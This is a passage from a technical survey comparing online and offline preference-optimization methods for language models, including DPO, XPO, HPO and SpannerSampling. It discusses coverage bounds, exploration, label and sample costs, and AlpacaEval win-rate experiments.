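Kim, Yun and colleagues also remove the coverage coefficient from the bound by choosing some responses deliberately. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution based on optimal experimental design. For each prompt, they set the response probabilities to minimize the largest squared norm of any response's centered features. They use a second design to set how often to use each prompt. Neither step uses labels, so a developer can prepare this half of the data before training.

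In the example of three responses on a line, the data contained only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The design splits its samples evenly between the two ends, $y_1$ and $y_3$, so it compares $y_1$ directly with the best response, $y_3$.

After the first round, the design data make the learned weights fairly accurate in every direction, so the new policy covers the target well. Samples from that policy then make the second estimate accurate in the directions where the target's responses vary. Two rounds with batches of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ are enough, where $d$ is the number of features. This batch size does not depend on a coverage coefficient.

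The design is hard to compute because it requires a search over all possible responses to every prompt. When responses are unrelated, the best design gives each the same probability, and for answers of 53 tokens, nearly all of those responses would be gibberish. Kim, Yun and colleagues leave a construction that needs less computation to future work, and their language-model experiments don't use the design.

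### Online DPO in language models

Those experiments test ordinary online DPO with reward models as annotators. On TL;DR summarization, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries per post in each of five rounds, and a larger reward model labeled them. The offline baseline trained for five epochs on the first round's data. Across five repeated runs, the online model's win rate and reward score rose substantially, while the offline model leveled off early and got worse after its first epoch.

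The baseline started from the same model and the same kind of data, so the experiment tests whether adding new rounds helps. It doesn't test the theorem, which concerns the total number of labels, because the online model was trained on five times as many labeled pairs.

For general chat, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

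| | Length-adjusted | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

Online DPO scored 4.2 points higher on the length-adjusted measure. Neither method was consistently better on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. New rounds helped preference distillation more, which trains on the reward model's predicted win probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Its length-adjusted win rate was 36.5% offline and 44.0% after three online rounds.

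Repeated rounds can also do harm if each round penalizes departures from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, as *REBEL*'s algorithm does. If every round is solved exactly with the same $\beta$, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, which concentrates on the highest-reward response as $K$ grows. In the chat experiment, the algorithm's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts part of the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%. These differences are small but fit the predicted pattern.

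### Responses that the starting model almost never gives

Online DPO can only learn about responses that its policy produces. Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and a prompt has two responses. The good one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, and the bad one has a reward of 0. The optimal policy almost always gives the good response and has a regularized value of 0.5, while the reference policy's value is about 0. Until the good response appears, every comparison is between two copies of the bad one, so the labels contain no information and the policy doesn't change. The good response takes an average of about 11,000 comparisons to appear. With $\beta=0.01$ and a reference probability of $e^{-50}$, the optimal value is still 0.5, but the good response takes an average of about $3\times10^{21}$ comparisons to appear.

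Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ but only six at $\beta=0.05$, so the formal bound is much weaker than the calculation above.

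The proposed remedy, XPO, adds a bonus for exploration. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. The loss includes $\alpha$ times the log probability of the reference policy's responses, so training makes those responses less likely and shifts probability toward responses the policy hasn't tried. In the two-response example, that probability can only move to the good response. The bonus is the offline imitation term with its sign reversed. If a policy wrongly favors an unseen response, the next label can correct it online, but offline the mistake may never be corrected.

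For linear rewards, XPO needs at most about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, however poorly the reference policy covers the optimum. But its exploration bonus makes the loss nonconvex, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to minimize it efficiently.

### Adding stored comparisons to exploration

XPO starts without any comparisons, although developers often have many. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, propose an algorithm called HPO that uses both. Each round has three steps:

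1. The current policy and a second policy, built from earlier rounds, each answer a new prompt, and an annotator labels the pair.
2. The algorithm draws $m$ pairs at random from the stored data.
3. It trains the next policy with the DPO loss on these $m$ pairs and all the new pairs so far, plus an exploration bonus like XPO's.

With $m=0$ the method is essentially XPO. For rewards between 0 and $R$, Theorem 1 guarantees that after $T$ new labels the best policy from any round has a shortfall in regularized value of at most order

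$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+m/T)\;S\;\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

ignoring further logarithms. Here $V$ bounds the size of implicit rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. The exploration coefficient $S$ measures how often training can meet pairs whose reward difference the earlier data didn't pin down. Stored comparisons can only reduce $S$, and they don't have to cover the optimal policy. Comparisons between two mediocre responses still help if they reveal the weights of features that good responses share.

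For linear rewards, Bose and colleagues state a stronger result. If the stored data cover all but $d_{\text{hyb}}$ of the $d$ feature directions well, the shortfall is of order $\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$. Lower bounds for purely online and purely offline learning are of order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ with $T$ labels. With 100 directions, 4 of them poorly covered, HPO would therefore need 25 times fewer new labels.

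This theorem can't be right as stated. If the stored data cover every direction, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is zero and the bound implies that a finite number of noisy labels gives a perfect policy. The last step of the proof sets $m$ in proportion to $T$ and mistakenly drops the well-covered directions. Each of them still contributes $\log(1+4T/(m\lambda))$, where $\lambda$ measures how well the data cover it. With $m=T$ and $\lambda=1$, this is 1.6. A covered direction contributes little only if $m$ is much larger than $T$, and then the factor $1+m/T$ in Theorem 1 cancels the benefit.

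A simulation supports the general idea. It had 500 possible responses, 100 features and 500 stored comparisons sampled from the reference policy. Offline methods did poorly with those comparisons. With the same total number of comparisons, including the stored ones, HPO reached a smaller shortfall than online DPO did with or without an exploration bonus. Bose and colleagues didn't test HPO on a language model. HPO also returns the best policy from all rounds, which a developer could identify only by estimating each policy's true regularized value.

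### Labels and samples are different costs

In the two-response example, the 11,000 comparisons before the good response appears are between identical responses, so they provide no information and don't need labels. The policy still has to generate those responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and generated responses separately for the same linear softmax policies. An algorithm in their framework can draw responses from any policy in the class, but it learns a response's features only by drawing it.

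They prove that coverage isn't needed for a small number of labels but is needed for a small number of samples. When there are enough features, any algorithm must in the worst case draw at least about

$$\min\big\{C^{\pi^*}_\infty,\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

responses for rewards with a range of 1, unless it labels at least an eighth as many responses as exist. Here $C^{\pi^*}_\infty$ is the largest density ratio of the optimal policy. The hard problem hides one good response. An algorithm can draw from the reference policy until that response appears, or it can try other policies in the hope that one produces it, but the number of policies to try grows exponentially with the number of features. (Kim, Yun and colleagues describe this theorem and Xie and colleagues' result as limits on the preference samples of any learner. The first limits generated responses, and the second applies to learners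 without deliberate exploration.)

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels. In the first phase, it draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests labels only when the difference between the two responses points in a direction that earlier pairs don't cover. The number of labels in this phase depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, but not on how many pairs the algorithm draws. In the second phase, it explores using its current reward estimate, but sets the estimated reward difference between two responses to zero if the first phase left that difference too uncertain. This keeps the new policy close enough to the reference policy that the algorithm can sample from the new policy by rejection.

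For a shortfall of $\varepsilon\le\beta$, the total number of labels is of order $R^2d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms. The number of generated responses grows polynomially with $C^{\pi^*}_\infty$. More computation can therefore handle a coefficient of 22,000, but no realistic amount of sampling would be enough for a response with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$.

Exploring one token at a time can reduce this requirement if the optimal policy has the same linear form at every token. The relevant coefficient is then defined over single tokens instead of whole responses, so it can be far smaller.

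### Giving offline training the online data

If online training does better because its data have better coverage, an offline method should do equally well with the same data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training, so the only difference was where the responses came from. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgment. Labels for the online method came from a smaller preference model, trained on the same comparisons that the offline method used.

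On summarization, chat and two assistant tasks, online training reached higher win rates than offline training and generally did better at the same reverse KL. The researchers then shuffled all the labeled pairs from the online runs and trained a new policy on them offline. Only the order of the data had changed, yet overall this policy did little better than ordinary offline training. In the original order, offline training reproduces the online run apart from small numerical differences. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply when the shuffling went beyond a certain point.

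Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone doesn't explain the gap between online and offline training. But training offline on the shuffled pairs nearly closed the gap on the Chatbot Arena data, and it did the same when the loss simply imitated the preferred response. The gap also narrowed on two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

The result is consistent with the coverage theorems. The saved data mix samples from about 4,000 successive policies in equal parts, so none of these policies has a density ratio above about 4,000 relative to the mixture. The data therefore cover the good policy that online training found. But the theorems for DPO require coverage of every policy that offline training might return, which the mixture doesn't guarantee. The experiment is evidence against the simpler idea that offline IPO will find a good policy as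 long as the data cover it.

In another test, both responses in every pair came from the final online policy. Offline training on these better responses improved the starting model only slightly, leaving it far worse than the policy that generated the data. Pairs with one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later policies.

### Changing the quality and source of DPO data

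In more recent experiments, the quality of the preferred response mattered more than that of the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to score five responses to each prompt, then built datasets that varied the quality of one response in each pair while holding the other's fixed. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was initially 12.7%. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst response always rejected, improving the preferred response from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always preferred, changing the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

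A larger quality gap between the two responses in a pair also seemed to help, but mostly because such pairs tended to have better preferred responses. When Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses identical and varied only the gap, the win rate changed by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They also tested a partly online version in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. They show that, for small $\beta$, its gradient is approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a small KL penalty. The two methods performed similarly, with win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback. Fresh samples add little here because they are always labeled as rejected.

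Better preferred responses extend the data's coverage toward high rewards, so these results fit the theory loosely. But the datasets differ in measured quality, and nobody computed density ratios. Tang and colleagues also found that high-quality pairs barely helped, so quality isn't always enough. The two studies differ in model size, loss and the source of the responses, so we can't tell which of these explains the disagreement. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) suggests improving the prompts instead. In its sampling experiments, better instructions raised the quality of both the best and the worst responses, which makes strong preferred responses more common in the data.

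Whether a model should learn from its own samples also depends on how good those samples are. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO on either stored UltraFeedback responses or the model's own. The same preference model labeled both kinds of responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
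|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive preference training, gained most from its own samples in both rounds. Zephyr, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, did best with stored data in the first round and its own samples in the second. One would expect this if a policy's own samples become informative only once it gives good responses often enough, although the experiment didn't measure coverage. Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind of data.

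To separate the source of the data from its other properties, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored responses. After a first round on stored responses, a second round on Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on stored responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that variety matters more at first and quality matters more later.

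They propose having the preference model compare the policy's own responses with the stored ones, then training on whichever source wins more often. This rule chose the better source in eight of the nine comparisons in the table. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples, when Zephyr's responses won 58% of the time but stored data still gave the larger gain.
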